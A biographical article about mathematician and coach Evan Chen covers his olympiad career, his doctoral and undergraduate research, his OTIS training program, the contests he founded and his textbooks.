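# Evan Chen: olympiad medalist, mathematics coach and author, and his path into testing AI on mathematics

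## From olympiad contestant to MIT doctorate

Evan Chen (陳誼廷), who goes by vEnhance online, is an American mathematician, olympiad coach and author. He won a gold medal at the 2014 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students, and completed a doctorate in number theory at MIT in 2025. For about a decade he has trained students for olympiads and helped choose the United States team, and more recently he has worked on testing what AI systems can do in mathematics.

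### The contest ladder

American students reach the IMO through a series of exams. The first are the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), multiple-choice papers scored out of 150, with one version for grade 10 and below (AMC 10) and another for grade 12 and below (AMC 12). High scorers go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 problems in three hours. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, and only the answer is graded. Results on the AMC 12 and the AIME together decide who takes the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where contestants write proofs. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), 250 students took the 2014 USAMO, which had six questions and lasted nine hours over two days. Students who qualify through the AMC 10 take a junior version, the USAJMO. The best performers attend the Mathematical Olympiad Program (MOP), a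 three-week summer camp, and further proof exams, the TSTST and TST, narrow the group to a national team of six.

The IMO consists of six proof problems worth 7 points each, 42 in all. Official graders, called coordinators, agree on each score with the leaders of the contestant's country. Dirk Laurie, the chief coordinator in 2014, told the South African news site htxt that a significant step toward a solution earns 1 point and very substantial progress without a solution earns 2. A contestant who has basically solved the problem but missed some cases gets 5, one with a minor lapse gets 6, and a full solution gets 7. On this account, a contestant who doesn't solve a problem usually gets at most 2 points.

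About half of all contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. According to the Singapore Mathematical Society, the cutoffs in 2014 were 29 points for gold, 22 for silver and 16 for bronze, and 49 of the 560 contestants won gold.

### Contest years

Chen came to contests with no special training. In *Math Contest Photos and History*, he recalls learning algebra from an ordinary workbook and refusing to believe a teacher who told him that prime factorizations are unique. He first heard of a math contest in 2008, at the start of 7th grade, when he tried out for a school math club. The tryout was an old test from MathCounts, a middle-school competition, and he had never seen so many problems he could not solve.

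He spent two years working through past papers and then placed in the top 12 of the first USAJMO, in 2010. He was only in 8th grade, so MOP did not invite him. In high school Zvezda Stankova mentored him at the Berkeley Math Circle, and on her advice he took some university courses. He otherwise studied past problems alone, tried writing a few of his own, and returned to his middle school as an amateur coach. He attended MOP in 2011 and 2012. His published score log shows how unevenly the years went:

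| Season | AIME (of 15) | National olympiad (of 42) | Other proof exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6 | USAJMO 37 | |
| 2011 | 5 | USAJMO 29 | TSTST, about 0 |
| 2012 | 10 | USAMO 21 | TSTST, about 40 |
| 2013 | 14 | USAMO 8 | Asian Pacific olympiad, 35 of 35 |
| 2014 | 9 | USAMO 41 | IMO 36 |

Chen had an odd season in 2013. He missed only one AIME question and had a perfect paper at the Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, but scored 8 points on the USAMO. The next year his USAMO score rose by 33 points, even though his AIME score fell by five. Two seasons of one student's results prove little, but they show how much scores on short-answer and proof exams can differ, and how misleading a single result can be.

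That one sitting kept him out of MOP in 2013, and so off that year's American team. It also ruled him out of the 2014 team, because selection for each year's team began with the previous year's USAMO and camp. Chen says there was then "no redemption" for a poor USAMO in 11th grade. He spent the summer of 2013 at the Research Science Institute, a research program for high-school students, working on an algebra project.

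### Gold for Taiwan

Chen held dual citizenship, so he could still try for Taiwan's team, and he spent his senior year flying back and forth for its selection camps. Chen (2014) wrote about the experience that August and assessed the camps' training methods. Taiwan's short selection quizzes were new to him, and he thought they were a better use of camp time than a full mock IMO because they reproduced an olympiad's time pressure in fewer hours. He also liked having students predict their scores after each exam, because it taught them what a full 7 means.

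Chen writes in *Homepage of Evan Chen* that he took the 2014 USAMO, the American national olympiad, in Taiwan from 12:30 to 5 in the morning. He scored 41 out of 42, according to his own log, and placed second, according to his CV. The MAA named him among the top 12, listed alphabetically and without scores. Although he was a winner, he could not join the American team that year.

At the IMO in Cape Town that July, he competed as TWN2, Taiwan's second contestant. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* credits "Evan Yiting Chen" with full marks on the first five problems and 1 point on the sixth, for 36 of 42 points, a gold medal and 12th place. His teammate Po-Sheng Wu had a perfect score. Taiwan won four golds and two bronzes and came third with 192 points, one point behind the United States. Chen called this one of Taiwan's strongest results in *The 55th International Mathematical Olympiad*.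 Taiwan's Ministry of Education listed his school as Irvington High School, USA, in its announcement.

### Degrees and summer research

Chen entered Harvard in 2014 and took Math 55, its famously demanding first-year mathematics course. He transferred to MIT after a year, received his bachelor's degree in mathematics in 2018, and stayed for a doctorate under the number theorist Wei Zhang. MIT's library dates his doctoral thesis to February 2025, though some copies of his homepage, last updated in April 2024, still list him as a graduate student.

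In his July 2022 CV, Chen lists 13th place in the 2015 Putnam, the main North American contest for undergraduates, and a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship. As an undergraduate, he also coached olympiad students, published a geometry textbook he had written in high school, and spent three summers on research.

He spent the summer of 2015 at Emory University in a program directed by Ken Ono, a number theorist with whom he wrote papers years later. There he wrote three papers with Peter Park and Ashvin Swaminathan. Linnik's theorem limits how far one must search for the first prime in an arithmetic progression, and two of the papers prove similar results for elliptic curves. The third is about Benford's law, a pattern in the leading digits of numbers. He spent the next two summers at Joe Gallian's program in Duluth, Minnesota, where he turned mostly to combinatorics. All nine research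 papers on his 2022 CV date from his undergraduate years. In January 2019 he received an honorable mention for the Morgan Prize, which recognizes undergraduate research.

### A result about sorting

One of the Duluth papers can be understood with almost no background. Suppose someone has to rank a set of items by comparing two at a time, and already knows how some pairs compare. Mathematicians call a set with only some pairs ordered a partially ordered set, or poset. A complete ranking that agrees with the known comparisons is a linear extension. The best next comparison splits the remaining rankings as evenly as possible.

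The balance constant measures how good that question can be. Any two items x and y split the rankings into those that put x first and those that put y first. The balance constant is the smaller share for the pair that splits the rankings most evenly. It is at most 1/2, and it is 0 only when the order is already complete.

If item a comes before item b and nothing is known about item c, the possible rankings are abc, acb and cab. Item a precedes c in two of them and b precedes c in one, so comparing c with either item splits the rankings 2 to 1, and the balance constant is 1/3. According to the 1/3–2/3 conjecture, which Sergey Kislitsyn proposed in 1968 and others later found independently, every finite poset has a balance constant of at least 1/3 unless its order is already complete.

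Chen (2017), in *A Family of Partially Ordered Sets with Small Balance Constant*, took up a related question: how close to 1/3 can a poset come, leaving aside the three-item example and the posets one builds by stacking copies of it with single items? In a 1999 survey Graham Brightwell had given a poset with balance constant 16/45, about 0.3556, and a family of posets whose constants approach 0.3596. He asked whether anyone could find a smaller constant above 1/3, and whether any family had a lower limit. Emily Olson and Bruce Sagan answered the question about a single poset in 2017 with 37/106, about 0.34906. Chen's family settles both questions, with constants approaching

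(93 − √6697)/32 ≈ 0.3488999.

The construction starts from two endless chains, a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … and b₁ < b₂ < b₃ < …, and adds relations between them in a pattern that repeats every five steps. Chen then keeps the first 5k items of each chain. Rankings are easy to count here because the last item must be the top of one chain or the other, and removing it leaves a smaller poset of the same kind. Because the pattern repeats, each count equals 164 times the count five steps earlier minus 27 times the count ten steps earlier. Solving this rule gives exact formulas and accounts for the square root of 6697.

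Small cases already come near the limit. With five items in each chain, there are 106 rankings, and the two top items split them 69 to 37. With ten in each, there are 17,366 rankings, split 11,307 to 6,059, so the smaller share is 0.34890. The rest of the proof shows that in the limit no other pair splits the rankings more evenly.

The result bears on the possible gap just above 1/3, though it neither proves nor refutes the conjecture. Marcin Peczarski later conjectured that no poset has a balance constant strictly between 1/3 and about 0.348843, which is only 0.00006 below Chen's limit. Gupta (2026), in *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*, checked every poset with up to 14 elements, including more than 1.3 trillion of the largest size, and found none in that gap. For posets that split into two chains, as Chen's do, Ashwin Sah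 has proved that there is a smaller gap, from 1/3 to about 0.33876.

Much less is known about posets in general. The best lower bound on the balance constant was about 0.2764 from 1995 until Aires, Chan and colleagues (2026) raised it by a tiny amount in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture*. They also proved the conjecture for posets with a large enough set of mutually incomparable items. The full conjecture was still open as of the October 2026 version of their paper, where they wrote that a complete solution would astonish them.

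### The doctoral work

Chen's thesis is in a much more technical field, but its central statement has a simple form, in which a number from geometry equals a number from calculus. The background is a formula that Benedict Gross and Don Zagier proved in 1986. It concerns the L-function of an elliptic curve, which combines information about the curve at every prime. The formula relates the derivative of such a function at one point to the size, in a precise sense, of certain special points on the curve. Later conjectures extend this relation to spaces of higher dimension. Wei Zhang proposed a way to prove them that relies on an identity called the arithmetic fundamental lemma.

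On the geometric side of the identity stands an intersection number, which counts how often certain shapes meet inside a special space. On the analytic side stands a weighted orbital integral. Roughly, one takes a matrix, runs through all the forms it takes under changes of coordinates, and adds up the values of a chosen test function, with weights that depend on a variable s. In the cases of interest the total is zero at s = 0, so the identity uses the derivative there:

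intersection number = −(ω / log q) × derivative of the orbital integral at s = 0.

Here ω is a sign, +1 or −1, and q is the size of a finite field that comes with the problem.

Despite its name, the lemma began as a conjecture. Zhang and others have since proved it for every odd prime, but only for the simplest test function. Yifeng Liu's "semi-Lie" version, which adds vectors to the matrices, is equivalent to the original, so it has been proved too. Chao Li, Michael Rapoport and Wei Zhang then conjectured that the original identity holds for a whole family of test functions, the spherical Hecke algebra, and proved this for 2 by 2 matrices.

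In *Semi-Lie arithmetic fundamental lemma for the full spherical Hecke algebra*, Chen (2025) states the matching conjecture for Liu's version, for matrices of every size n. The case n = 1 was already known. He proves the first new case, n = 2, and leaves it as a conjecture for n ≥ 3.

His proof computes both sides and shows that they agree. For the analytic side, he derived a formula for the orbital integral as a finite sum of powers of q, then differentiated it. One choice of inputs, for instance, gives log q times the polynomial 23q¹³ + q¹² + q¹¹ + … + q + 1. For the geometric side, he replaced the original space with a simpler one, which is possible only when n = 2, and used a 1993 formula of Gross and Keating to calculate the intersection numbers. A lemma playfully named "No ultrametric MasterCard logo" states that two disks in the kind of space he uses never partly overlap.

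Li, Rapoport and Zhang had shown that for n = 2, the analytic side of the original version loses nearly all information about the test function, because the possible outcomes form a space of only two dimensions. Chen found that in the semi-Lie version, different test functions always give different outcomes when n = 2. He conjectures that the same holds for every larger n.

Work in this area still tends to stop at n = 2. *Arithmetic Siegel-Weil for the spherical Hecke algebra* (2026) proposes a related identity in the same setting, and its Theorem A also covers n = 2. The geometric side of that identity depends on operations that mathematicians expect to commute, meaning their order should not matter. For n = 2 there is only one such operation, so there is no order to consider. Chen's full thesis, *Explicit formulas for weighted orbital integrals* (2025), goes a step further on the analytic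 side, with calculations for the n = 3 case of the conjecture by Li, Rapoport and Zhang.

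## Coaching the US team and running OTIS

Chen did most of his coaching while he was studying at MIT. He began grading the USAMO in 2015, the year after he last took it, and by 2019 he had a part in every stage between that exam and the IMO. Chen lists these posts in his 2022 CV, and his later writing gives some of the end dates:

| Post | Years | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Head grader and assistant academic director, MOP | From 2016; still assistant director in 2025 | Lectures, grading, exam design, logistics, managing assistants |
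| Coordinator, US team selection tests | 2017–2024 | Design and grading of the tests for the IMO, the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the Romanian Master of Mathematics |
| Observer with the US delegation, IMO | 2017–2019 | Advice on the vote that picks the problems, help with the students' trip, defense of the team's papers |
| Co-editor-in-chief, USAMO | 2019–2022 | Followed earlier work as a grader, problem author and committee member |

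Po-Shen Loh, not Chen, was the team's head coach from 2014 through 2023, according to Yicai Global's *All Sectors Must Explain Their Existence and Value to Society*. Chen lists Loh as his reference for both the MOP and the selection posts. Chen may have left MOP since. Students at the camp hold their own contest, ELMO, and ELMO (2026) was subtitled "Evan Left MOp :(". This is at most weak evidence, because the contest takes a new joke name every year.

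It bothered Chen that he was training students for olympiads while setting the exams that decided which of them would represent the country. In *January newsflash*, Chen (2024) announced that he would hand the tests over to Andrew Gu, Gopal Goel and Luke Robitaille after that year's TSTST. He told the volunteers that his double role had "never felt quite right". He had accepted it because years earlier the tests could not have run without such help. There was no mailing list or process for selecting problems, and too few people were proposing them. By 2024 a large group of volunteers was writing and reviewing problems on a set timeline, and he had made almost no important decisions himself for a few years.

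Chen mentions no case in which a student gained an unfair advantage. Coaches often also write the exams in a field this small, and Chen was not the only one with both roles. In *Olympiad Training for Individual Study (OTIS)*, he names Goel among the former staff of his training program, along with Ankan Bhattacharya, who coordinated the selection tests with him.

### How IMO graders agree on a score

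As an observer at the IMO, Chen helped defend the American papers during grading. He later worked on the other side as a coordinator, first for online IMOs during the pandemic and then in person in 2024 and 2025. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (Chen, 2025) describes the work in detail, mostly through problem 5 of 2024, which Chu Cheuk Hei of Hong Kong proposed.

In that problem, Turbo the snail wants to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no two monsters share a column. When Turbo runs into a monster, he returns to the top and starts again, remembering what he has seen. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can cross.

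The answer is three. Two attempts can fail, because Turbo may meet a monster in the first cell he enters in the second row, and on his next attempt he may meet another in the first cell he enters in the third row. To succeed in three, he first searches the second row until he finds its monster. If it is not at either end of the row, he tries to go around it on one side, stepping down to the third row and then across to the cell directly beneath the monster. The third row has only one monster, so if it blocks him on that side, the other side is safe. From the cell beneath the first monster, the column is clear to the bottom.

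The harder case is a monster at the end of the second row, where Turbo can pass on only one side. He then moves down the board in a staircase pattern, away from that edge. If he meets a second monster, he knows that the rest of its row is safe. On his third attempt he stops just short of it, walks back along its row to the edge of the board, and goes straight down the column below the first monster.

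Coordinators first solve the problem themselves. They then have to write the marking scheme before seeing any student's work, which Chen considers one of the hardest parts of the job. Unusually, his team could describe essentially every strategy that succeeds in three attempts, using a region of the board it called the "happy triangle". Any correct solution had to fit this description, so the coordinators could plan for what students might write. The first draft of the scheme still took almost a whole day, and Chen missed the opening ceremony to work on it.

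The scheme had items labeled A to K, but only two mattered for nearly all papers. Item G gave 1 point for the idea in the easier case, where Turbo can pass the monster on both sides. Item H gave 1 point for the idea in the harder case, which is to cut behind the upper of two monsters. The team struggled to write items that were easy to read and covered every possible solution. It settled for wording that was clumsy but had no loopholes, and Chen prepared most of an appendix of diagrams.

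The students' papers arrived on the afternoon of the second exam day, and meetings with the teams' leaders began the next morning. Chen read from about 3 p.m. to 1 a.m. Most papers earned 0, 1 or 7 points. Contestants write in their own languages, but Chen could often follow the argument from their drawings when he couldn't read the text.

At the meetings, leaders make the best honest case for their students and translate where necessary, while the coordinators try to apply one standard to every country. Chen found the meetings much friendlier than people suggest when they joke that the leaders are defense attorneys and the coordinators are prosecutors. He compares his own part to customer service, because he spent several appointments explaining items G and H with the same speech and diagrams. A few cases were difficult, but none on any of the six problems came close to needing a decision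 by the full jury of leaders.

Planning went less well the next year, when he worked on problem 3, about a class of functions called "bonza". Correct solutions resembled one another, but the coordinators had no complete description of them. They argued at length over a deduction that, as far as Chen recalls, no student made, and they had not prepared for some mistakes students did make, such as a construction that was right except for a single value. Several times Chen had to call over the problem captain, who led the coordinators on that problem, to tell a team leader that the marking scheme was as strict as it looked. Chen had solved the problem within an hour of waking up on the first morning, although he considers himself lucky to solve a problem 3 in four and a half hours. He correctly concluded that it was easier than the jury had thought and that the medal cutoffs would be high.

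Chen planned to coordinate again at IMO 2026. In *What I'm up to now* (2026), he wrote on June 15 that he would attend if his visa application was ever read. The event ran in Shanghai from July 10 to 20, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). In his *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, dated July 17, Chen describes what "some coordinators tried" on problem 6. They attempted to prove a more general statement about sets of primes, ignoring the order of the integers, but the statement was false. His knowledge of this suggests that he was among the coordinators, but he does not say so in the notes.

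### How OTIS works

Chen's main teaching project is OTIS (Olympiad Training for Individual Study), which he started in 2015 as an ordinary class with lectures, homework and five students. By November 2023 it had 400 students and no classes. In a blog essay that month, Chen called its core "a Python web server that serves PDF files". Enrollment roughly doubled to about 800 in 2025–26, and the program opened applications for its twelfth year, 2026–27.

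OTIS costs $240 per semester, with two semesters a year. According to the *OTIS Syllabus* (Chen, 2025), admission does not depend on ability to pay, and financial aid covers a student's full demonstrated need. Students of any age and from any country may apply.

Applicants to OTIS submit written homework. Chen explains in *OTIS Application Homework* that the program has more places than applicants, so he does not rank them and probably won't score their work. He wants to know whether they can solve olympiad problems, write clearly and find the time. They may look things up, consult other people if they credit them, and email Chen for help, since asking for help is part of how the program works. They may not use generative AI. Most problems come from olympiad topics such as geometry and inequalities, but one requires a computer program to count the pairs of primes p and q for which p² + q³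 contains each digit from 0 to 9 exactly once, as 109² + 1163³ = 1,573,049,628 does. A few questions at the end check whether applicants have read the syllabus.

Once admitted, students choose topics from a catalog of units. Each unit is a handout at one of three levels, which correspond roughly to IMO results of honorable mention or bronze, bronze or silver, and silver or gold. Most begin with "walkthroughs", which imitate a lecture by splitting a hard problem into steps. One walkthrough covers a problem from IMO 2003, which is to prove that for every prime p there is a prime q that does not divide nᵖ − p for any integer n. In the first step, the student shows that q must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by p. This limits the search to primes of the form pk + 1, and the next step narrows it further.

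After the walkthroughs, students get 15 to 25 olympiad problems. They must work on a few of them and choose among the rest until they reach a target number of points. Chen assigns points based on how much he likes a problem and how much he thinks it teaches, so a hard problem may be worth 3 points and an easier one 9. He introduced this system in 2018 and considers it one of the program's biggest improvements. It leads students to count the problems they have solved instead of those they have left.

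OTIS has no deadlines. To keep students moving, the website releases units gradually. A student starts with a few, can choose another after submitting one, and can have at most nine open at a time. In earlier years students could open everything at once, and Chen found that many put work off and never returned to it.

Students who get stuck can take hints from an online collection, and for many problems they can also read the solution. They don't have to ask permission, so they needn't feel guilty about giving up. Chen thinks strong students usually give up too late. In his view, students learn more in the first hour or two on a problem than in the next six, and long waits for feedback slow learning.

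The website also gives each student a level, as in a video game. It depends on four totals: points from units, hours of work that students report themselves, "spades" from practice exams and side activities, and "diamonds" from codes hidden around the site. The level is the sum of the square roots of these totals, each rounded down. A student with 400 points, 225 hours, 50 spades and 10 diamonds would be at level 20 + 15 + 7 + 3 = 45, and could reach level 46 by earning either 41 more points or just 6 more diamonds. Chen admits that he may have taken the game too far, but he thinks the time students spend hunting for codes is worthwhile because it makes them more interested in the program.

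Much of the teaching now happens among the students. In 2023 the program's server on Discord, a chat platform, had about 800 members, and a question there usually got an answer within an hour. Chen wrote the rest of the system in Python, including the website, a database of problems and the tools that assemble solution packets. The website's code is public, and students can add features to it. They may also try to break into the site, as long as they leave other students' data alone and report what they find. Chen says OTIS would not exist without this software, and he credits routine work, such as answering email and fixing unclear solutions, as much as the mathematics.

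The program stopped grading work closely as it grew. Students submit outlines of a few sentences, and Chen scrolls through them for wrong answers and common errors. He warns that he will probably miss subtle mistakes. Nobody grades the practice olympiads anymore either.

### The case against lectures

Chen designed OTIS around his belief that good written text teaches olympiad mathematics better than lectures do. Early in his career he wrote that a program needed in-person meetings, but he now says that years of running OTIS without them proved him wrong.

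His argument in the 2023 essay is mostly practical. Readers can set their own pace and don't have to copy from a blackboard while trying to listen. A teacher who learns that a passage is confusing can correct it at once, and every later student gets the improved version. Lectures also reward showmanship. Chen noticed that he was choosing flashy topics and cutting useful material to make his classes more popular, which was one reason he gave no lectures at MOP in 2023. He did give one there in 2025, on curves of degree higher than two, but didn't post the handout until the following May, when he explained on his blog that the same worry about showmanship had made him reluctant.

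Chen concedes that lectures have two advantages. Students can ask questions and get immediate answers, though he thinks the Discord server now largely serves that purpose. Lectures also motivate people, because listening to a person is more pleasant than reading. He accepts that a typical high-school student would not study alone and might absorb at least something from a compulsory class. This advantage shrinks as students become more motivated.

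That concession limits his case. OTIS students must be able to study independently, and they have to complete a set of olympiad problems to get in. They also either pay or ask for aid, which Chen believes makes people more serious too. The program's growth shows that many such students want what he offers, but without a comparison group it can't show that they learn more from text than they would from good lectures. It also doesn't show that the method would suit an ordinary classroom, and Chen does not claim that it would.

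The argument also depends on the quality of the writing. Chen asks teachers to stop leaving steps "as an exercise" and to take solutions as seriously as the lesson, because motivated students are often too proud to ask about a step they can't fill in. The packets he helped prepare for official American contests include alternative solutions, color diagrams and examples of what goes wrong when a condition is dropped. He believes this work has a noticeable effect on the US team's results at the IMO, but he calls this a "self-serving conjecture". It would be hard to test, since team members also attend MOP and learn from many other teachers and books.

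### New contests for writing proofs

Even with better text, students still need someone to read their proofs and give feedback. In *After AMM 2026*, Chen (2026) complains that typical American high-school students can get this feedback only a few times a year. He has helped create two contests that offer it outside the official path to the IMO.

The first is the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), which he founded and directed through 2025. It is an online contest with six proof problems over two days, like the USAMO. The organizers chose the word "ersatz" to make clear that it is not the national olympiad (USEMO, 2025). The MAA does not sponsor it, and the results play no part in selecting the US team. Volunteers do most of the work, although a laboratory at Peking University paid for the director and the lead graders in 2024 and 2025.

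In October 2025, 139 students submitted at least one paper to the US Ersatz Math Olympiad. Chen (2025), in *The 7th US Ersatz Math Olympiad*, published the marking schemes with the results, which lets students see the kind of rules that IMO coordinators normally keep private. For the geometry problem, an incomplete solution could earn at most 3 points, and an essentially correct one earned at least 5. Guessing the right fixed point earned 1 point, but other unproved claims earned nothing. Unfinished coordinate calculations generally got no credit.

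Chen passed the job of director to Anant Mudgal, starting with the 2026 contest. Mudgal was one of Chen's first students, competed for India at the IMO from 2015 to 2018, and has coached the Indian team since 2019. Chen had built a group of people who could run the contest without him, as he had for the selection tests.

He now works part-time as Head Writer for OMEGA, the Organization for Math Engagement and Growth in America. In March 2026, Chen (2026) described it in *American Masters in Mathematics 2026* as a four-month-old nonprofit with four staff members. OMEGA aims to eventually run programs for thousands of students, but Chen proposed starting with a single contest, the American Masters in Mathematics (AMM). Students have four and a half hours to solve five proof problems worth 7 points each. Chen thought it "ridiculous" to tell students that they could write a proof only after scoring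 at least 13 on the AIME. He also wanted them to meet one another, which they could not do in an online contest such as USEMO.

About 200 contestants came to the first AMM, in Denver in May 2026. Chen's team had drafted the exam in less than three weeks. He put some university algebra and analysis on the syllabus because he thinks olympiads confine students to too narrow a range of mathematics. The second problem, which tested a little real analysis, was harder than the organizers wanted, even though they had simplified its statement.

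After the exam, contestants could talk with reviewers about their work. OMEGA had planned these sessions to give each student comments on a proof, without the negotiation over points that takes place at the IMO. Some reviewers were unsure which problem to discuss because of confusion over schedules. Many students instead asked the reviewers to explain problems they had not finished, or stayed to chat about mathematics and life. Chen thought the sessions had worked. He gave most of the credit for the event to a colleague, Yia, who until about April had handled nearly everything except the problems.

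## The textbooks, the blog and the difficulty scale

Chen's case for text over lectures depends on having good text to give students, and he has written much of it himself. His work includes a printed geometry textbook, a free introduction to higher mathematics of more than 1,000 pages, and a blog, Power Overwhelming, where he writes about how people learn mathematics and what contests are for. In 2019 he began publishing difficulty ratings for olympiad problems, a decision he came to regret.

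### A geometry textbook from a school office

Chen began *Euclidean Geometry in Mathematical Olympiads* in September 2013, when he was a high-school senior taking only two classes. The superintendent found out and made him an office assistant for three periods a day. In *Notes on Publishing My Textbook*, Chen (2016) recalls that the job left him plenty of free time, which he spent in the office typing up four years of contest experience at about half an hour per page. By April 2014 he had 333 pages, which he submitted to the MAA.

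Review took about half of the 30 months from first draft to publication. One reviewer advised against publishing the book, saying nobody would want to buy it. Others found it too informal, so Chen dropped the title "Geometra Galactica" and renamed Part II from "Dark Arts" to "Analytic Techniques". He was surprised that nobody checked the whole manuscript for mathematical accuracy. He paid friends $40 per chapter to look for mistakes, plus a bonus of up to $40 that grew with the square of the number they found. He estimates that he and his helpers corrected about 2,000 errors before the book came out in March 2016.

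The book has 311 pages, with about 300 problems and 250 figures. Part I covers angles, circles, ratios of lengths and some standard configurations. Part II turns geometry into algebra using trigonometry, complex numbers and barycentric coordinates, which describe a point by weights on the corners of a triangle. Part III covers inversion, a transformation that swaps the inside and outside of a circle, and projective geometry, which studies properties that stay the same under a change of perspective. Most chapters present theory, then worked examples, then problems. Every problem has at least one hint at the back, and its hints together outline the solution.

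The first chapter is about angle chasing, which means finding angles from other angles until the desired relation appears. In a free companion to the book, *Auto-Generated EGMO Solutions Treasury*, Chen (2025) solves a typical problem from a 1996 Russian olympiad. Points E and F lie on side BC of a convex quadrilateral ABCD, with E closer to B. The task is to prove that ∠FAC = ∠EDB, given that ∠BAE = ∠CDF and ∠EAF = ∠FDE.

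The segment EF makes equal angles at A and D, which are on the same side of it, so A, E, F and D lie on one circle. Opposite angles of a quadrilateral inscribed in a circle add up to 180°, so ∠DAE + ∠EFD = 180°. Since E, F and C are on a line, ∠DFC must equal ∠DAE. The angles of triangle CDF then give

∠DCB = 180° − ∠CDF − ∠DFC = 180° − ∠BAE − ∠DAE = 180° − ∠DAB.

So the opposite angles of ABCD also add up to 180°, and its four corners lie on a second circle. On that circle, ∠BAC = ∠BDC, because both angles stand on the chord BC. Each of them consists of three smaller angles:

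∠BAC = ∠BAE + ∠EAF + ∠FAC and ∠BDC = ∠CDF + ∠FDE + ∠EDB.

The first two terms match by assumption, so the third must match too. The proof needs only basic facts about angles, and the hard part is noticing two circles that are not in the problem statement.

On his page for *Euclidean Geometry in Mathematical Olympiads (EGMO)*, Chen writes that readers need no geometry, only the ability to follow proofs and "a good deal of courage". Hunacek (2016), in a review with the same title as the book, thought readers should have a good understanding of high-school geometry. He considered the book very valuable for contestants and their coaches but a poor choice for a university course. He found the theory often cursory, noting that Chen never really explains why every point has barycentric coordinates, though a line or two of linear algebra would be enough. He also found most of the problems very hard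 and warned that the many without solutions might frustrate readers. The MAA published the book and also hosted the review on its site, but Hunacek's criticisms are specific. They mostly concern classroom students, for whom Chen was not writing.

The errors are a problem for contestants too. One printed solution solves the wrong problem, and an early proof about angles in a circle covers only one case. Chen keeps a public list of corrections, and in October 2024 he wrote in *Errata for E.G.M.O* that he had no plans for a second edition.

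### Should training help?

Chen's success gave him a different worry. In *Make training non zero-sum*, Chen (2018) recalls that barycentric coordinates were almost unknown at olympiads when he was in high school. He had a few formulas and no proofs, so he spent his 2012 spring break working out the theory and searching for problems where it might help, which he found immensely rewarding. A few years later, any student could buy those results and much more for $60.

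Chen feared that contests would demand ever more obscure techniques and that students who couldn't afford training would fall behind. At the 2017 IMO, however, he learned that his book had helped make contests fairer, because students in many countries had struggled to find suitable geometry materials.

Chen thought the opposite danger might be worse. If organizers tried to write problems that nobody could train for, they might drop geometry and turn the IMO into an IQ test, where students could no longer improve by working hard. He concluded that contests should reward training, as long as students gain more from it than points. He thought that spending many hours on the problems in a 300-page PDF might be meaningful training, but that just buying the PDF was not.

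He also sells training, as he acknowledges in the essay. He writes that if his students did well only because of his class, he would be turning money into contest results, which he considers pointless and perhaps unethical. He answers that the students do the work and keep what they learn. That is a good defense of the learning, but it doesn't settle whether the training is fair, since a national team has only six places.

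By 2024 he was arguing against the other extreme. Some students had complained that a contest problem was unfair because it mentioned Brianchon's theorem, which says that if all six sides of a hexagon touch a circle, its three main diagonals meet at one point. In *Brianchon is fair game*, Chen (2024) replies that the best students in the country could derive this from theorems they already know. Pascal's theorem says that when the corners of a hexagon lie on a circle, the opposite sides meet at three points on one line. Exchanging points and lines, a standard method in projective geometry, turns Pascal's theorem into Brianchon's. Chen accepts that exams need some informal limits, or the IMO would become a trivia contest, but he wants good preparation to include coping with small surprises.

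### An Infinitely Large Napkin

Chen's longest book introduces contest students to mathematics beyond the olympiads. In *The Napkin project (v1.5)*, Chen imagines having lunch with high-school friends who ask what category theory is. To explain it he needs an example from group theory, which they haven't learned, and by the time he has written the definition of a group on a napkin, they have forgotten why he brought it up. He thinks he could have explained it all if he'd had forty hours instead of forty minutes, and the book is his attempt to do so.

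Chen started *Napkin* in December 2014 and posted the first drafts in July 2016, according to *First drafts of Napkin up!* (Chen, 2016). He wrote it for curious readers who are comfortable with proofs but know little higher mathematics. It begins with groups and metric spaces, then covers linear algebra, analysis, algebraic number theory, topology and algebraic geometry. One part leads up to Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring numbers. Another ends with forcing, the method Paul Cohen used to show that the continuum hypothesis cannot be proved from the usual axioms of set theory.

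Olympiad problems appear even in the advanced chapters. The algebraic number theory material ends with the IMO 2003 problem about nᵖ − p, which OTIS students also solve in a walkthrough. The book's solution uses the Chebotarev density theorem, which describes how often primes behave in particular ways in larger number systems.

*Understanding with System 1*, Chen (2019), explains the ideas behind the book's style. Chen borrows a distinction from *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between fast, intuitive thought (System 1) and slow, deliberate thought (System 2). For Chen, understanding a mathematical idea means grasping it with System 1. His example is the set of fractions a/b with a and b both odd. A beginner shows that these form a group under multiplication by checking each rule in turn. Someone with experience sees at once that the product of two such fractions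 is another one and that division by zero can't occur.

Chen therefore advises against trying to understand a proof by rereading it line by line. For the Chinese remainder theorem, he suggests asking why a sequence that goes up in steps of 7 must contain multiples of 3. Adding 7 raises the remainder on division by 3 by one, so the remainders cycle through 0, 1 and 2. In 1, 8, 15, for instance, the third number is a multiple of 3. The theorem extends this idea to any two divisors with no common factor, for which every pair of remainders can occur together.

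*An Infinitely Large Napkin* applies this advice even to its page layout, with examples in red boxes, major theorems in blue and important ideas in bold green. Chen explains that the book's definitions and theorems are usually complete and precise, but that he puts explaining why a result should be true ahead of proving it formally. This suits a first tour of a subject, but readers who want every proof will need other books, some of which the appendix recommends.

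The current version, 1.6, dates from October 2024 and has more than 1,030 pages. The PDF is free, and the source files are on GitHub, where anyone can propose corrections. A group of readers is writing solutions to the problems, some of them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Chen is open about the gaps in *Napkin*. In *Napkin v1.5 and more*, Chen (2019) noted that he had yet to write the probability chapters when he released that version. In the *Appendix* to version 1.6, he calls algebraic geometry the weakest part of the book and admits that he knows relatively little about it. After several chapters he has only just finished defining a scheme, which he considers the first central definition of the subject.

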